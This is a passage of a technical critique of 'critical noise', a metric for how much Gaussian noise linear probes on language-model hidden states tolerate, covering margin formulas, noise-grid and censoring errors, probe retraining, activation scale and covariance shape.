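| 30 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.51 |

The clean accuracy is well above 0.6, so the layer qualifies. In the table, accuracy first falls below 0.6 at σ = 30, where it is 0.54, so the critical noise is 30.

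With the original grid, which stops at σ = 10, no noise level would bring the accuracy below 0.6, so the published rule would give a critical noise of 10. A layer that still had 90% accuracy at σ = 10 would get the same value. With a threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.6, the critical noise would be 10 on either grid.

σ* is also sensitive to small errors. The accuracy at σ = 10 is only one point above the threshold, and another set of draws could easily put it at 0.59, which would change σ* from 30 to 10 even though the accuracy curve had barely moved. The curve probably crosses the threshold near σ = 12, and the coarse grid accounts for the gap between that and 30. It is therefore worth publishing the whole row of accuracies, not just σ*.

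### A new probe for every checkpoint

A probe trained at an early checkpoint and reused throughout can fail at later checkpoints even when the property is just as easy to read. The hidden states drift as training continues, so the direction that encodes the property can change while the frozen probe still uses the old direction.

Suppose the two classes lie at equal distances on either side of the probe's boundary, and further training rotates the line between them by 60 degrees. Since the cosine of 60° is 0.5, the separation measured by the frozen probe halves, and so does its critical noise. A new probe would measure the same separation as before, so using the frozen one would lead to a false report that robustness had fallen.

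Drift of this kind can be fast. Dingeto found that the performance of frozen probes on small models fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further training steps. The hidden states still contained the information, since multiplying the new ones by a matrix and adding a constant restored the old probes' performance in all nine cases tested. Fitting this correction required about 7,000 pairs of hidden states and no labels. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance, so the hidden states had also changed shape.

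Duan found the same problem in fine-tuned models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning with small add-on weight matrices (LoRA and its variants), 43% to 54% of frozen probes lost at least 0.05 in AUROC. After quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, only 1% to 3% lost that much. In a check on 42 cases, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

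How much the hidden states drift depends on the stage of training and on which tokens the probe reads. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) moved probes between base models and their post-trained versions, and the probes lost little accuracy when they read the tokens of the text being judged. A researcher can't know in advance whether a particular model will behave this way, but retraining the probe on that model takes seconds and avoids relying on the transfer.

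Retraining also lets you recognise a real loss. In another experiment, Dingeto gave a model an extra training objective that kept 64 chosen words easy to decode, then continued training without it. The AUROC of newly trained probes fell from about 0.98 to 0.83 within 250 steps, and to 0.79 by step 2,000, close to the 0.77 of a model that never had the objective. Drift can't explain this fall, because the probes were new each time.

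A frozen probe is still the right choice for someone who has deployed a probe as a monitor and wants to know whether it will keep working after the next model update. That requires a different experiment because it tests the probe rather than the property.

### Summarising over layers

Reblitz-Richardson reports the critical noise of each layer and the average over layers. The average can mislead because the grid levels are so far apart. If 15 layers have a critical noise of 3 and one has 100, the average is about 9, three times the value of nearly every layer, while the median is 3. The median also works better for layers recorded as "> 100", which have no exact value to average. Layers with an undefined critical noise should be left out of the summary, and their number should be reported. If there is room, a plot of critical noise against layer is better than any single number.

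### Software and hardware

Reblitz-Richardson's code is available as *DeepSteer*, an open-source Python toolkit under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its `MoralFragilityTest` takes a dataset and a list of noise levels, and it works with any standard language model from the Hugging Face library. The example list of noise levels in the documentation for version 0.1.0 stops at 10, so users should supply a longer one. The documentation also describes a dataset pipeline that matches moral sentences by word count with neutral ones about subjects such as cooking, weather and sports. A probe could tell these apart by topic, and topic may well remain detectable under a lot of noise. The paper's experiments use a later version of the dataset, made of minimal pairs, which users have to select with `dataset_version="v2"`.

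Reblitz-Richardson ran all the experiments on one MacBook Pro with 24 GB of memory in about six hours of computing time, including the 37 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model, 20 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuning runs. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB in 16-bit precision, and the documentation recommends at least 32 GB of memory on a Mac. The stored hidden states take only about 31 MB per checkpoint for 480 sentences, 16 layers and 2,048 entries per vector.

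### What to report

Readers can't interpret a critical noise of 10 without knowing the settings that produced it. The table lists these settings, with the values from Reblitz-Richardson's moral-word experiment.

| Item | Value in the study | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, per layer | about 95% on average from step 4,000 | Shows whether σ* is defined and how far the probe had to fall |
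| Noise grid | 0.1 to 10, later extended to 100 | Shows which values are only lower bounds |
| Threshold τ | 0.6 | A higher threshold gives a lower σ* |
| Draws of noise | 10 in the revised version | Determines how much of the result is luck |
| Random seeds | 42 for the split, none set for the probe's starting weights | Lets others repeat the run and judge its variability |
| Test size | 96 sentences | Sets the precision of every accuracy |
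| Pooling | average over all tokens | Changes the meaning of σ by a factor of √T |
| Activation scale | noise in raw activation units | The same σ disturbs small activations more than large ones |

For the last item, the most useful figure is each layer's activation RMS (the root mean square of its hidden-state entries), which lets a reader rescale the noise afterwards. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the compositional measurement on three more splits, each split's seed also set the probe's starting weights, so the spread between those runs combines variation from the split and from the starting weights. To separate the two, a researcher has to vary one while holding the other fixed.

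## What critical noise measures

A researcher can calculate a linear probe's critical noise, σ*, from the margins of the test sentences alone, without adding any noise. σ* therefore can't reflect anything about a layer that the margins leave out, which weakens the claim that it detects redundancy.

### The margin formula

A linear probe labels a sentence by the sign of its score, **w** · **h** + b. Let yᵢ be +1 or −1, depending on the correct label of sentence i. The margin of that sentence is

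mᵢ = yᵢ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + b) / ‖**w**‖

where ‖**w**‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the length turns the score into a distance, so multiplying **w** and b by ten leaves the margin unchanged.

Noise ε changes the score by **w** · ε. The entries of ε are independent normal numbers with standard deviation σ, so this weighted sum is also normal, with standard deviation σ‖**w**‖. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) takes the same step for data drawn from two normal clusters. After division by ‖**w**‖, the noise has moved the margin from mᵢ to mᵢ + σz, where z is a single standard normal number. The probe still labels the sentence correctly if the new margin is positive, which happens with probability Φ(mᵢ/σ). Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal number falls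 below x, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) = 0.84. Averaging over the n test sentences gives the expected accuracy:

A(σ) = (1/n) Σ Φ(mᵢ/σ)

The exact critical noise is the σ at which A(σ) equals the threshold τ. In code, this takes two steps:

```
m = y * (H @ w + b) / norm(w)
solve mean(Φ(m / σ)) = τ for σ
```

The revised version of Reblitz-Richardson's paper uses a closed-form calculation of this kind to recheck its fine-tuned models. A non-linear probe has no single **w**, so testing it still requires random draws of noise.

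In 2,048 dimensions, a noise vector with σ = 1 has a length of about 45. Only its component along **w** affects the score, and that component has a typical size of 1. The rest moves the hidden state parallel to the boundary.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the same relation for a single input to an image classifier. If the classifier is linear, its error rate under Gaussian noise of a given standard deviation σ determines the distance from the image to the boundary, whatever the number of dimensions. In the paper's example, a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary 0.23 away from the image. For an image with 3,072 values, the noisy copies lie about 5.5 away, more than 20 times as far as the boundary.

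The margin, meaning the distance from an activation to the probe's boundary, is a better measure of security than σ*. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that critical noise in raw units is the relevant quantity for adversarial robustness, but an adversary can choose the direction of the push rather than adding random noise. Suppose every test sentence lies 1 unit from the boundary and the probe gets 95% of them right. The critical noise is then about 3.5, and noise vectors of that strength are about 160 units long. A push of just over 1 unit, straight at the boundary, would flip any of the correct labels.

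### How clean accuracy and the threshold affect the result

Suppose that all test sentences lie at the same distance m from the boundary, and that a fraction a of them lie on the correct side. Noise flips correct and incorrect labels at the same rate, so the formula becomes

A(σ) = aΦ(m/σ) + (1 − a)(1 − Φ(m/σ))

and setting this equal to τ gives

σ* = m / Φ⁻¹((τ − 1 + a) / (2a − 1))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The multiples of m in the table are arithmetic from this formula, not measurements. In the last column, τ lies halfway between clean accuracy and chance.

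| Clean accuracy | τ = 0.55 | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.75 | τ halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 7.96m | 3.95m | 1.48m | 1.48m |
| 0.95 | 7.16m | 3.54m | 1.31m | 1.48m |
| 0.77 | 4.27m | 2.07m | 0.56m | 1.48m |

At τ = 0.6, a probe with 77% clean accuracy has a critical noise about 40% lower than a probe with 95%, even though every sentence is just as far from the boundary. Lower clean accuracy alone can therefore make a property look more fragile. Raising the threshold to 0.75 increases this gap, while using the halfway threshold removes it. This is a good reason to report a halfway value alongside the usual one when the probes differ in clean accuracy.

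The penalty comes from the sentences that the probe gets wrong. When σ is large compared with the margins, Φ(m/σ) is close to 0.5 + 0.4m/σ. Putting this into the formula with τ = 0.6 gives a useful rule of thumb:

σ* ≈ 4 × the average margin

Misclassified sentences have negative margins and pull the average down. If 77% of the sentences have margin m and 23% have margin −m, the average is 0.54m, and the rule gives a critical noise of 2.16m, close to the exact value of 2.07m.

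How much a given error rate lowers σ* depends on how far the misclassified sentences lie from the boundary. The table is based on the pessimistic assumption that they lie as far from it as the correctly classified ones. If the margins instead follow a normal distribution with mean 1, most misclassified sentences lie near the boundary. σ* is then 3.90 at 95% clean accuracy and 3.71 at 77%, a difference of only 5%. A histogram of the margins shows which assumption is closer to the truth.

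Reblitz-Richardson suggests that lack of headroom may be one reason the compositional probe tolerates less noise than the moral-word probe. At the end of the training run, average critical noise in raw units was about 1.8 for the compositional probe and 4.7 for the moral-word probe, a ratio of 2.6. Under the table's assumption, the gap in clean accuracy would account for a factor of 1.7, leaving a factor of only about 1.5 for a difference in distance. Under the bell-curve assumption, the accuracy gap would account for almost none of the ratio if the average margins were equal. The published averages aren't enough to tell which assumption fits better, but the stored margins could be.

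When each class has the same number of sentences, the average margin is half the distance between the two class averages, measured along **w**. The constant b drops out because it raises the margins of one class and lowers those of the other by the same amount. So at a threshold as low as 0.6, σ* mainly measures how far apart the class averages lie in the probe's chosen direction, and depends little on how tightly each class clusters.

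Noise can improve a probe's accuracy if its boundary is badly placed. Suppose a probe classifies 55% of the sentences correctly, each at a distance of 5 from the boundary, and the other 45% incorrectly, each at a distance of 0.1. Its clean accuracy is below the threshold, so its σ* is undefined. Adding noise with σ = 1 flips nearly half of the wrong labels and almost none of the right ones, which raises accuracy to 76%. This probe needs a better b, but the layer may still represent the property well.

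### Does critical noise detect redundancy?

Reblitz-Richardson says critical noise is sensitive to both margin and redundancy, because a feature encoded in many directions tolerates noise that would destroy any one of them. Reblitz-Richardson concedes that the metric can't distinguish the two. The formula supports the stricter conclusion that redundancy affects σ* only if it changes the margin.

Suppose k entries of the hidden state each carry the property, with value +m for one class and −m for the other. A probe that gives each of these entries a weight of 1 has a score of ±km and a weight vector of length √k, so its margin is √k × m. Four copies of the signal therefore double the critical noise, because the copies add up fully while the independent noise in the four entries partly cancels out.

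A layer with a single entry of strength 2m has the same margin as the four-entry layer, and so the same σ*. Deleting one informative entry from each layer still leaves a new probe on the four-entry layer with a margin of 1.73m, but it removes the property from the single-entry layer entirely. Gaussian noise can't reveal this difference because it disturbs all directions at once without removing any.

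Redundancy can also leave σ* unchanged. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a hidden state that stores a label y twice, as (y, y). A probe that reads only the first entry has a margin of 1, as it would without the second copy, while a probe that reads both has a margin of 1.41. Whether the extra copy raises σ* depends on which probe training finds.

To test for redundancy, a researcher has to remove a direction and check whether the property is still decodable. Iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), does this repeatedly:

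1. Train a probe and scale its weight vector to length 1, giving **ŵ**.
2. Delete that direction from every hidden state: **h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **ŵ**)**ŵ**.
3. Train a new probe on what is left.
4. Repeat until new probes do no better than chance, and count the deleted directions.

*Null It Out* explains that deleting one direction is often not enough to remove a property, because several directions can each capture part of it. Jiang found this in small models trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd or even. After one deletion, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

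It usually took many deletions to bring the probes down to chance. The layers had 128 entries, and Jiang stopped after 100 deletions. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and model, at least some runs reached that limit before the probes fell to chance. The number of deletions needed also varied widely between runs of the same model on the same task. For one model on the odd-or-even task, the average was 72, but one run needed only 23.

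These counts only approximate the number of copies. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) gives a linear regression counterexample in which the procedure fails to find the best directions to delete. The probe's direction is also only an estimate, which can be far off when the training set is small. If it is 60 degrees away from the true direction, deleting it leaves 87% of the separation between the classes (the sine of 60°), and a property stored in a single direction will survive several rounds of deletion. An error of this size is quite possible with 384 training sentences in 2,048 dimensions.

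A researcher can calibrate the count by assigning random labels to the sentences, adding an artificial signal of realistic strength along one direction, and counting how many deletions it takes to remove that signal. If the artificial signal takes eight deletions and the real property takes nine, there is little evidence of redundancy.

### Errors from the noise grid

Most published values of σ* come from a grid of noise levels, and the grid can distort them badly. The table applies the formula to layers with 95% clean accuracy, sentences at equal distances and a threshold of 0.6. It uses invented margins and the two grids that Reblitz-Richardson used.

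| Margin | Exact σ* | Reported, grid up to 10 | Reported, grid up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 3.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 8.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 3.0 | 10.6 | 10 (maximum) | 30 |
| 8.0 | 28.3 | 10 (maximum) | 30 |
| 30.0 | 106.3 | 10 (maximum) | 100 (maximum) |

The margins 0.8 and 1.0 differ by 25%, but their reported values differ by more than a factor of three. The margins 1.0 and 2.5 differ much more but get the same value. Within its range, the grid always rounds up, because σ* is the first grid level at which the probe has already failed.

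Averaging over layers doesn't reliably smooth this out. If the exact critical noise of one layer falls from 30.1 to 29.9, its reported value drops from 100 to 30. In a 16-layer model, that lowers the average by 4.4. This is almost as large as the average itself in Reblitz-Richardson's revised paper, which reports 4.7 for the moral-word probe at step 36,000.

### Layers that never fail

At the top of the grid, the error changes direction, because a layer that never fails gets the highest noise level tested as its value, which is only a lower bound on its critical noise. Statisticians call such a value *censored*, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends.

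Censoring also lowers averages. At step 4,000 of the OLMo-2 1B run, the average critical noise was 10 on the original grid and 18.3 on the longer one. More draws of noise can't fix this, because every draw has the same limit.

Rescaling censored values can create a spurious difference between models. Suppose two models both get the maximum value of 10, and a researcher divides by the typical size of their activations, 2 in one model and 2.5 in the other. The results are 5 and 4, so the first model looks more robust, although the test found neither model's breaking point. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled for activation size on the five-level grid, the order of the fine-tuned models appeared to reverse, and the closed-form calculation showed that censoring was responsible.

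The formula sets no maximum noise level. As σ grows, A(σ) approaches 0.5, so any probe that starts above the threshold drops below it at some finite noise level.

### Sampling error

Near the threshold, accuracy on 96 test sentences has a standard error of about 0.05 for one draw of noise and 0.016 for the average of ten. The formula gives the average over infinitely many draws, so the only remaining error comes from the choice of test sentences. That standard error is about 0.005 if the sentences are all equally far from the probe's decision boundary and accuracy without noise is 95%.

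The accuracy curve is nearly flat where it crosses the threshold, so a 10% change in σ changes accuracy by only about one percentage point. Standard errors of 0.05, 0.016 and 0.005 in accuracy therefore correspond to errors of roughly 50%, 16% and 5% in σ*. The 5% is a best case, because the error is larger when the margins vary a lot between sentences.

When σ* is chosen from a grid of noise levels, an error in accuracy can move it by a whole level. In the worked example above, where accuracy at σ = 10 was just over the threshold, this would happen about one time in four even with ten draws.

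The formula takes so little computation that a researcher can also put an interval around the exact value of σ*. Researchers usually do this by drawing test pairs at random with replacement, keeping both sentences of a pair together, and recomputing σ* a thousand times. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty from the test set, but not from training the probe.

### The margin belongs to the probe

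Many boundaries can separate the same hidden states, and each has its own margins. The sentences about betraying and greeting a woman have the made-up hidden states (3, 1) and (1, 2). All three probes in the table label both sentences correctly.

| Weights | b | Margin of both sentences | σ* at τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | −2.5 | 1.12 | 4.4 |
| (1, −1) | −0.5 | 1.06 | 4.2 |
| (0, −1) | 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

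The hidden states are identical in all three rows, so the twofold difference in σ* comes entirely from the probe. The first row has the largest margin any linear probe could achieve on these two points. A measured σ* describes the trained probe, and a better probe on the same layer might tolerate much more noise.

The probe that training finds depends on the algorithm. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studied the standard classification loss on data that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. It showed that plain gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, gradually turns the weights towards the boundary with the largest margin. The margin is the ordinary Euclidean distance from the boundary to the nearest data point, and isotropic noise tests the same kind of distance.

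This convergence is extremely slow. The gap to the largest margin shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Since the logarithm of 2,500 is twice the logarithm of 50, going from 50 steps to 2,500 would only about halve the gap. The training loss falls much faster, in proportion to 1/t, so a tiny loss doesn't mean the margin has converged.

Soudry and colleagues point out that if training treats the constant b as one more weight, gradient descent maximises a slightly different margin, one that penalises a large b. For the two imaginary sentences, this gives a margin of 1.03 instead of 1.12. Subtracting the average training hidden state from all hidden states before fitting restores the margin to 1.12 in this example, because the best boundary then passes through zero.

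Reblitz-Richardson trains the probes with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam tends to maximise a different margin, the ℓ∞ margin, which divides the score by the largest single weight instead of the length of the whole weight vector. Maximising this margin tends to make all the weights about equally large. For the two imaginary sentences, this gives the probe with weights (1, −1).

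The loss of noise tolerance can be much larger when a few entries carry most of the signal. Suppose a hidden state has 100 entries, where one separates the classes by ±2 and the other 99 by ±0.1 each. Weights proportional to these values give the largest Euclidean margin, 2.23. Adam tends toward equal weights, which give a margin of only 1.19. Both probes are 100% accurate, but the critical noise is 8.8 for the first and 4.7 for the second.

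Real probes trained with Adam may not behave this way. The proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes that every step uses the full training set. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, showed that with one example per step, Adam can converge to the Euclidean solution on some datasets and to other boundaries on others. The proof also leaves out a tiny constant that Adam uses in practice to avoid division by zero. Earlier work found that with this constant, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent, but Zhang and colleagues argue that people seldom train long enough to see this. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam still had not reached the largest Euclidean margin after two million passes through a small dataset. Reblitz-Richardson's probes stop after 50 passes, so none of these long-run results predicts their margins.

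### Checking the result with other probes

Fitting a second probe whose solution doesn't depend on when training stops is better than training the first one longer, because the margin converges so slowly. A linear support vector machine directly finds the boundary with the largest Euclidean margin on the training sentences. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary as its penalty on squared weights shrinks towards zero, but Soudry and colleagues note that it generally doesn't when the penalty stays above zero, as it ordinarily does.

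Ridge regression, which Dingeto used for the frozen-probe experiments, gives a different boundary but has its own advantage. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, split the hidden states into uncorrelated directions and derived the weight that the probe gives to each:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here λ is the penalty strength and n is the number of training examples. Without a penalty, a slight chance correlation with the target can give a very large weight to a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary. Such weights make **w** longer and the probe very sensitive to noise in those directions.

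Emneby and colleagues tested a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, with probes that estimated which state the process was in. The unpenalised probe had a lower error than the ridge probe, so choosing by accuracy alone would have selected it. But the variance of the hidden states was only about 10⁻⁸ along its direction, compared with 5.1 along the ridge probe's direction. The standard deviation was therefore about 20,000 times larger along the ridge direction. These probes predict continuous values, so strictly they have no σ*, but a classifier with the same geometry would have a critical noise thousands of times lower without the penalty.

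As λ grows, the direction of the ridge weights approaches that of the covariance between the activations and the target. For two classes of equal size, this direction runs from one class average to the other. By the rule of thumb above, it also has roughly the highest critical noise, because it maximises the distance between the class averages along **w**. But it doesn't account for how the sentences are spread within each class, so it can have lower clean accuracy, and no single probe is best for both clean accuracy and critical noise.

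A reasonable way to check a reported difference in σ* between layers or checkpoints is to recompute σ* with a support vector machine and with a ridge probe whose penalty λ was chosen on part of the training data. The hidden states should first be centred and brought to a common scale so that a given λ has the same effect on all of them. If the layers or checkpoints keep the same order under every probe, the difference probably lies in the hidden states. If the order changes, the original result may only reflect the probe weights Adam had reached when training stopped.

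## Choosing the size and shape of the noise

Noise of the same strength can overwhelm one layer and barely affect another. In the early layers of OLMo-2 1B, the entries of a hidden state have a typical size (RMS) of about 0.13, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is more than twice as large as those entries. In the late layers the RMS is about 1.0, so the same noise is less than a third as large as the entries.

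Noise also has a shape. It can be equally strong in every direction, be strongest in the directions where the hidden states already vary, or point straight at the probe's boundary. Size and shape can each change the result by a factor of ten or more for the same model.

### Larger hidden states tolerate more noise

Suppose a researcher multiplies every hidden state in a layer by c. The layer still holds the same information, and moving the boundary out by the same factor keeps every label the same. But every margin is now c times as large, and so is σ*, since it depends only on the margins. With the weights (1, −1), the two imaginary sentences at (3, 1) and (1, 2) had a critical noise of 4.2. Multiplying both by 8 moves them to (24, 8) and (8, 16) and raises the critical noise to about 34.

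The hidden state also grows as it passes through a model, because it is a running total, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its outputs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that if all the outputs have the same RMS and point in unrelated directions, the RMS of their sum increases with the square root of their number. A 16-layer model that adds two outputs per layer has added 2 after the first layer and 32 after the last, so the RMS of its activations should grow about fourfold between those layers.

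Reblitz-Richardson measured roughly eightfold growth on OLMo-2 1B, from 0.13 to 1.0, with 1.66 at the last layer. The later layers must therefore add larger outputs, or outputs that partly line up. This growth depends on the model's design. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* divides the running total of outputs by the square root of their number to keep its size steady, so its layers should be easier to compare.

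To correct for scale, Reblitz-Richardson divided each layer's hidden states by their RMS at every checkpoint, retrained the probes, and added noise to the rescaled states. Before the correction, the ratio of critical noise in the late layers to that in the early layers was 14.7 at step 10,000 and 7.1 at step 36,000. After it, the ratio stayed between 1.8 and 3.1, and at 8 of the 37 checkpoints critical noise no longer increased from the early to the middle to the late layers. Most of the apparent gain in robustness with depth was therefore due to activation size.

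The first version of the paper contained the error. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) recounts that it was found in a fresh re-reading after publication. That account mistakenly says the paper had reported late layers as more fragile, when it had reported them as more robust.

Another reason to prefer relative noise is that many transformers rescale the hidden state before each block of computation uses it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) points out that in these models, the next block's computation depends far more on the hidden state's direction than on its scale. The effect of noise therefore depends on its size relative to the vector it is added to. OLMo-2 rescales each block's output instead of its input, so the argument applies to it less directly.

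### The remaining factor of two

The remaining twofold difference between late and early layers may come from the shape of the hidden states' covariance, and Reblitz-Richardson doesn't treat it as a real difference in robustness. Covariance describes how much the hidden states vary in each direction and which entries vary together. RMS can't capture this because it is a single number.

Suppose each of a layer's 2,048 entries has a standard deviation of 1. A second layer is identical except that one entry, unrelated to the property, has a standard deviation of 100. The RMS of the second layer is 2.4 instead of 1. If the probe ignores that entry, the raw critical noise is the same in both layers, but after dividing by the RMS, the second layer looks 2.4 times more fragile. A large constant entry also inflates the RMS, but subtracting the average hidden state first fixes this.

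A *whitened* control would deal with shape as well as size. The researcher would whiten the hidden states, which means re-expressing them in coordinates where they vary equally in every direction, and then add the noise. In the original coordinates, this noise is strongest in the directions where the hidden states vary most. Reblitz-Richardson proposes this control but did not run it.

Full whitening takes a lot of text. The covariance of 480 sentences covers at most 479 of the 2,048 directions, so a researcher needs more sentences or a statistical correction. For a linear probe that already exists, there is a shortcut:

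whitened σ* = σ* / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the hidden states along the probe's weight vector, or equivalently the standard deviation of the probe's scores divided by ‖**w**‖. If s includes the difference between the two classes, the average margin can't exceed s. Since σ* is about four times the average margin at a threshold of 0.6, the whitened value then can't go much above 4. Using the spread within each class for s removes this limit.

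If the late layers still had twice the critical noise after whitening, that would mean they separate the classes better relative to their natural variation. If the ratio fell to 1, the shape of the covariance would be enough to explain the difference.

Two more mundane explanations also need to be ruled out. The grid levels are about three times apart, so if every early layer scores 10 and the late layers are split evenly between 10 and 30, the ratio of the averages is exactly 2. Computing σ* from the margins would remove this effect. The retrained probes may also differ from the originals, because Adam ran with the same settings on rescaled data. Dividing the raw ratio of 7.1 by an eightfold growth in scale gives 0.9, not 2, so something other than simple division seems to be involved. However, the RMS figures are given without a training step, so they may not describe the step-36,000 checkpoint.

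### When to normalise

Reblitz-Richardson recommends raw σ* for comparisons within a layer and RMS-normalised σ* for comparisons across layers. He describes the confound as strictly cross-layer and treats comparisons of one layer across checkpoints, or of matched layers in different architectures, as safe.

The paper's own figures are inconsistent with this for checkpoints. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average raw σ* of the moral-word probe fell from 18.3 to 4.7, with declines in the early, middle and late layers. If each layer's scale had stayed the same, the average σ* normalised by that scale would also have fallen, but it rose from 13.8 to 15.0. The activations must therefore have shrunk, by very roughly a factor of four.

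Three models that Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned from the step-1,000 checkpoint also support this. Their average RMS values were between 2.2 and 2.5, higher than the RMS of any single layer in the depth profile above. The paper's discussion section attributes much of the movement across checkpoints to scale, so the recommendation is inconsistent with the rest of the paper.

McClendon and colleagues identified weight decay as a cause of this kind of shrinkage. Developers usually train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Activations still grow early in training, but later the effect of the decay outweighs that growth and they shrink. When McClendon and colleagues continued training from near the peak without weight decay, the median activation size kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning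 rate also declined. Their controlled runs used small models, so the percentages may not carry over to OLMo-2 1B, but the runs show that one layer's scale can change a good deal during ordinary training.

It is safer to normalise whenever two sets of activations may differ in scale, as they may across layers, checkpoints, fine-tuned copies, architectures and ways of averaging over tokens. Raw values are enough when the hidden states are identical, for example when two probes are applied to the same sentences at the same layer of the same checkpoint. It is easy to publish the raw value, the normalised value and the RMS together.

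Reblitz-Richardson defends raw σ* across layers as a measure of practical sensitivity, meaning the absolute amount of noise a layer tolerates. This would be useful for a disturbance that has the same absolute size in every layer, but common disturbances don't. Rounding errors, for instance, grow in proportion to the numbers being rounded.

### Critical noise is very large

After RMS normalisation, σ* is the ratio of the noise's length to the hidden state's length. At step 36,000, the normalised average was 15.0, so the noise was 15 times as long as the hidden state.

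Noise like that turns the vector about 86 degrees from its original direction, so almost nothing of that direction remains. The coarse grid may have inflated the average by a factor of up to 3.3, but the noise would still be 4.5 times as long as the hidden state. "Fragile" is therefore a relative term here, since even a layer with half the average critical noise withstands noise larger than its own activations.

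The probe withstands the noise because nearly all of it runs parallel to the probe's boundary. If every sentence lies equally far from the boundary and clean accuracy is 95%, a σ* of 15 corresponds to a margin of 4.2, which is 9% of the hidden state's length of about 45. The noise is about 160 times as long as the shortest push that moves a typical sentence across the boundary, the same ratio as in the earlier adversary example.

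This factor is the product of 45, the square root of the number of entries (2,048), and 3.5, which comes from the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, the factor would be 59. In a model with 4,096 entries per hidden state, it would be 227, even with the same margins and σ*. Raw noise lengths are therefore a poor way to compare models of different widths.

### From random noise to the worst case

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the comparison between random noise and the shortest push to Gaussian noise with any covariance Σ. They compared the length of noise that flips a label with a given probability to the distance from the boundary. The ratio between them is, up to a constant,

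‖**w**‖ / ‖√Σ **w**‖

with Σ scaled so that its total variance is 1. If a share q of the noise's variance falls along **w**, this equals 1/√q. Isotropic noise in d dimensions has q = 1/d, so the ratio is √d, a result that *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already derived for uniform random noise. Noise that lies entirely along **w** has q = 1, and the advantage of randomness disappears.

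The constant depends on the chosen probability of a flip, and the theorem covers only probabilities below one third. When clean accuracy is 95%, noise at the σ* for the 60% threshold flips about 39% of the labels, so the theorem does not apply. The margin formula gives the exact constant for this case, which is the 3.5 above.

An adversary may not be able to push in every direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) analyses an adversary who can choose the best push only within m randomly chosen dimensions out of d. For a linear classifier, the shortest successful push is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. This factor falls to 10 when the adversary controls 1% of the dimensions.

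The table applies these results to an imaginary layer with 2,048 entries, a normalised σ* of 15 and a clean accuracy of 95%. In this example, all sentences are equally far from the boundary, the hidden states average to zero, and they vary along **w** only because the sentences lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

| Disturbance | Length relative to the hidden state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | 15 | Accuracy falls to 60% |
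| Noise with the hidden states' own covariance | 3.5 | Accuracy falls to 60% |
| Best push within 20 random directions | 0.95 | A typical correct label flips |
| Best push in any direction | 0.09 | A typical correct label flips |

Covariance-matched noise does more damage than isotropic noise in this example because the hidden states vary a lot along the probe's direction. If the sentences within each class also varied along **w**, even less noise would be enough. Isotropic noise can do more damage when a probe relies on a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary, as the unpenalised probe of Emneby and colleagues did, because it swamps the signal in that direction while covariance-matched noise adds very little along it.

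Isotropic noise measures only the margin. Covariance-matched noise measures the margin relative to natural variation between sentences. Worst-case noise is relevant when someone may try to fool the probe.

### Dominant directions

A common summary of covariance shape is the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many directions carry a substantial share of the variance:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

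The λᵢ are the variances along the principal components, which are uncorrelated directions in the data. The PR is 1 if one direction has all the variance, and d if d directions share it equally. Two directions with variances of 3 and 1 give 16/10 = 1.6. A PR estimated from n sentences can't exceed n − 1, so a small sample makes any layer's variance look concentrated in few directions.

Reblitz-Richardson found very different shapes in models of similar size. The table gives the share of variance in the largest entry, and the PR before and after *standardising* (dividing each entry by its own standard deviation).

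| Model | Largest entry's share of variance | PR, original | PR, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 1.4% | 43 | 94 |

Qwen's participation ratio of 1.0 means that nearly all of its activation variance lies along one direction. The largest single entry has only 59% of the variance, so several large entries probably rise and fall together.

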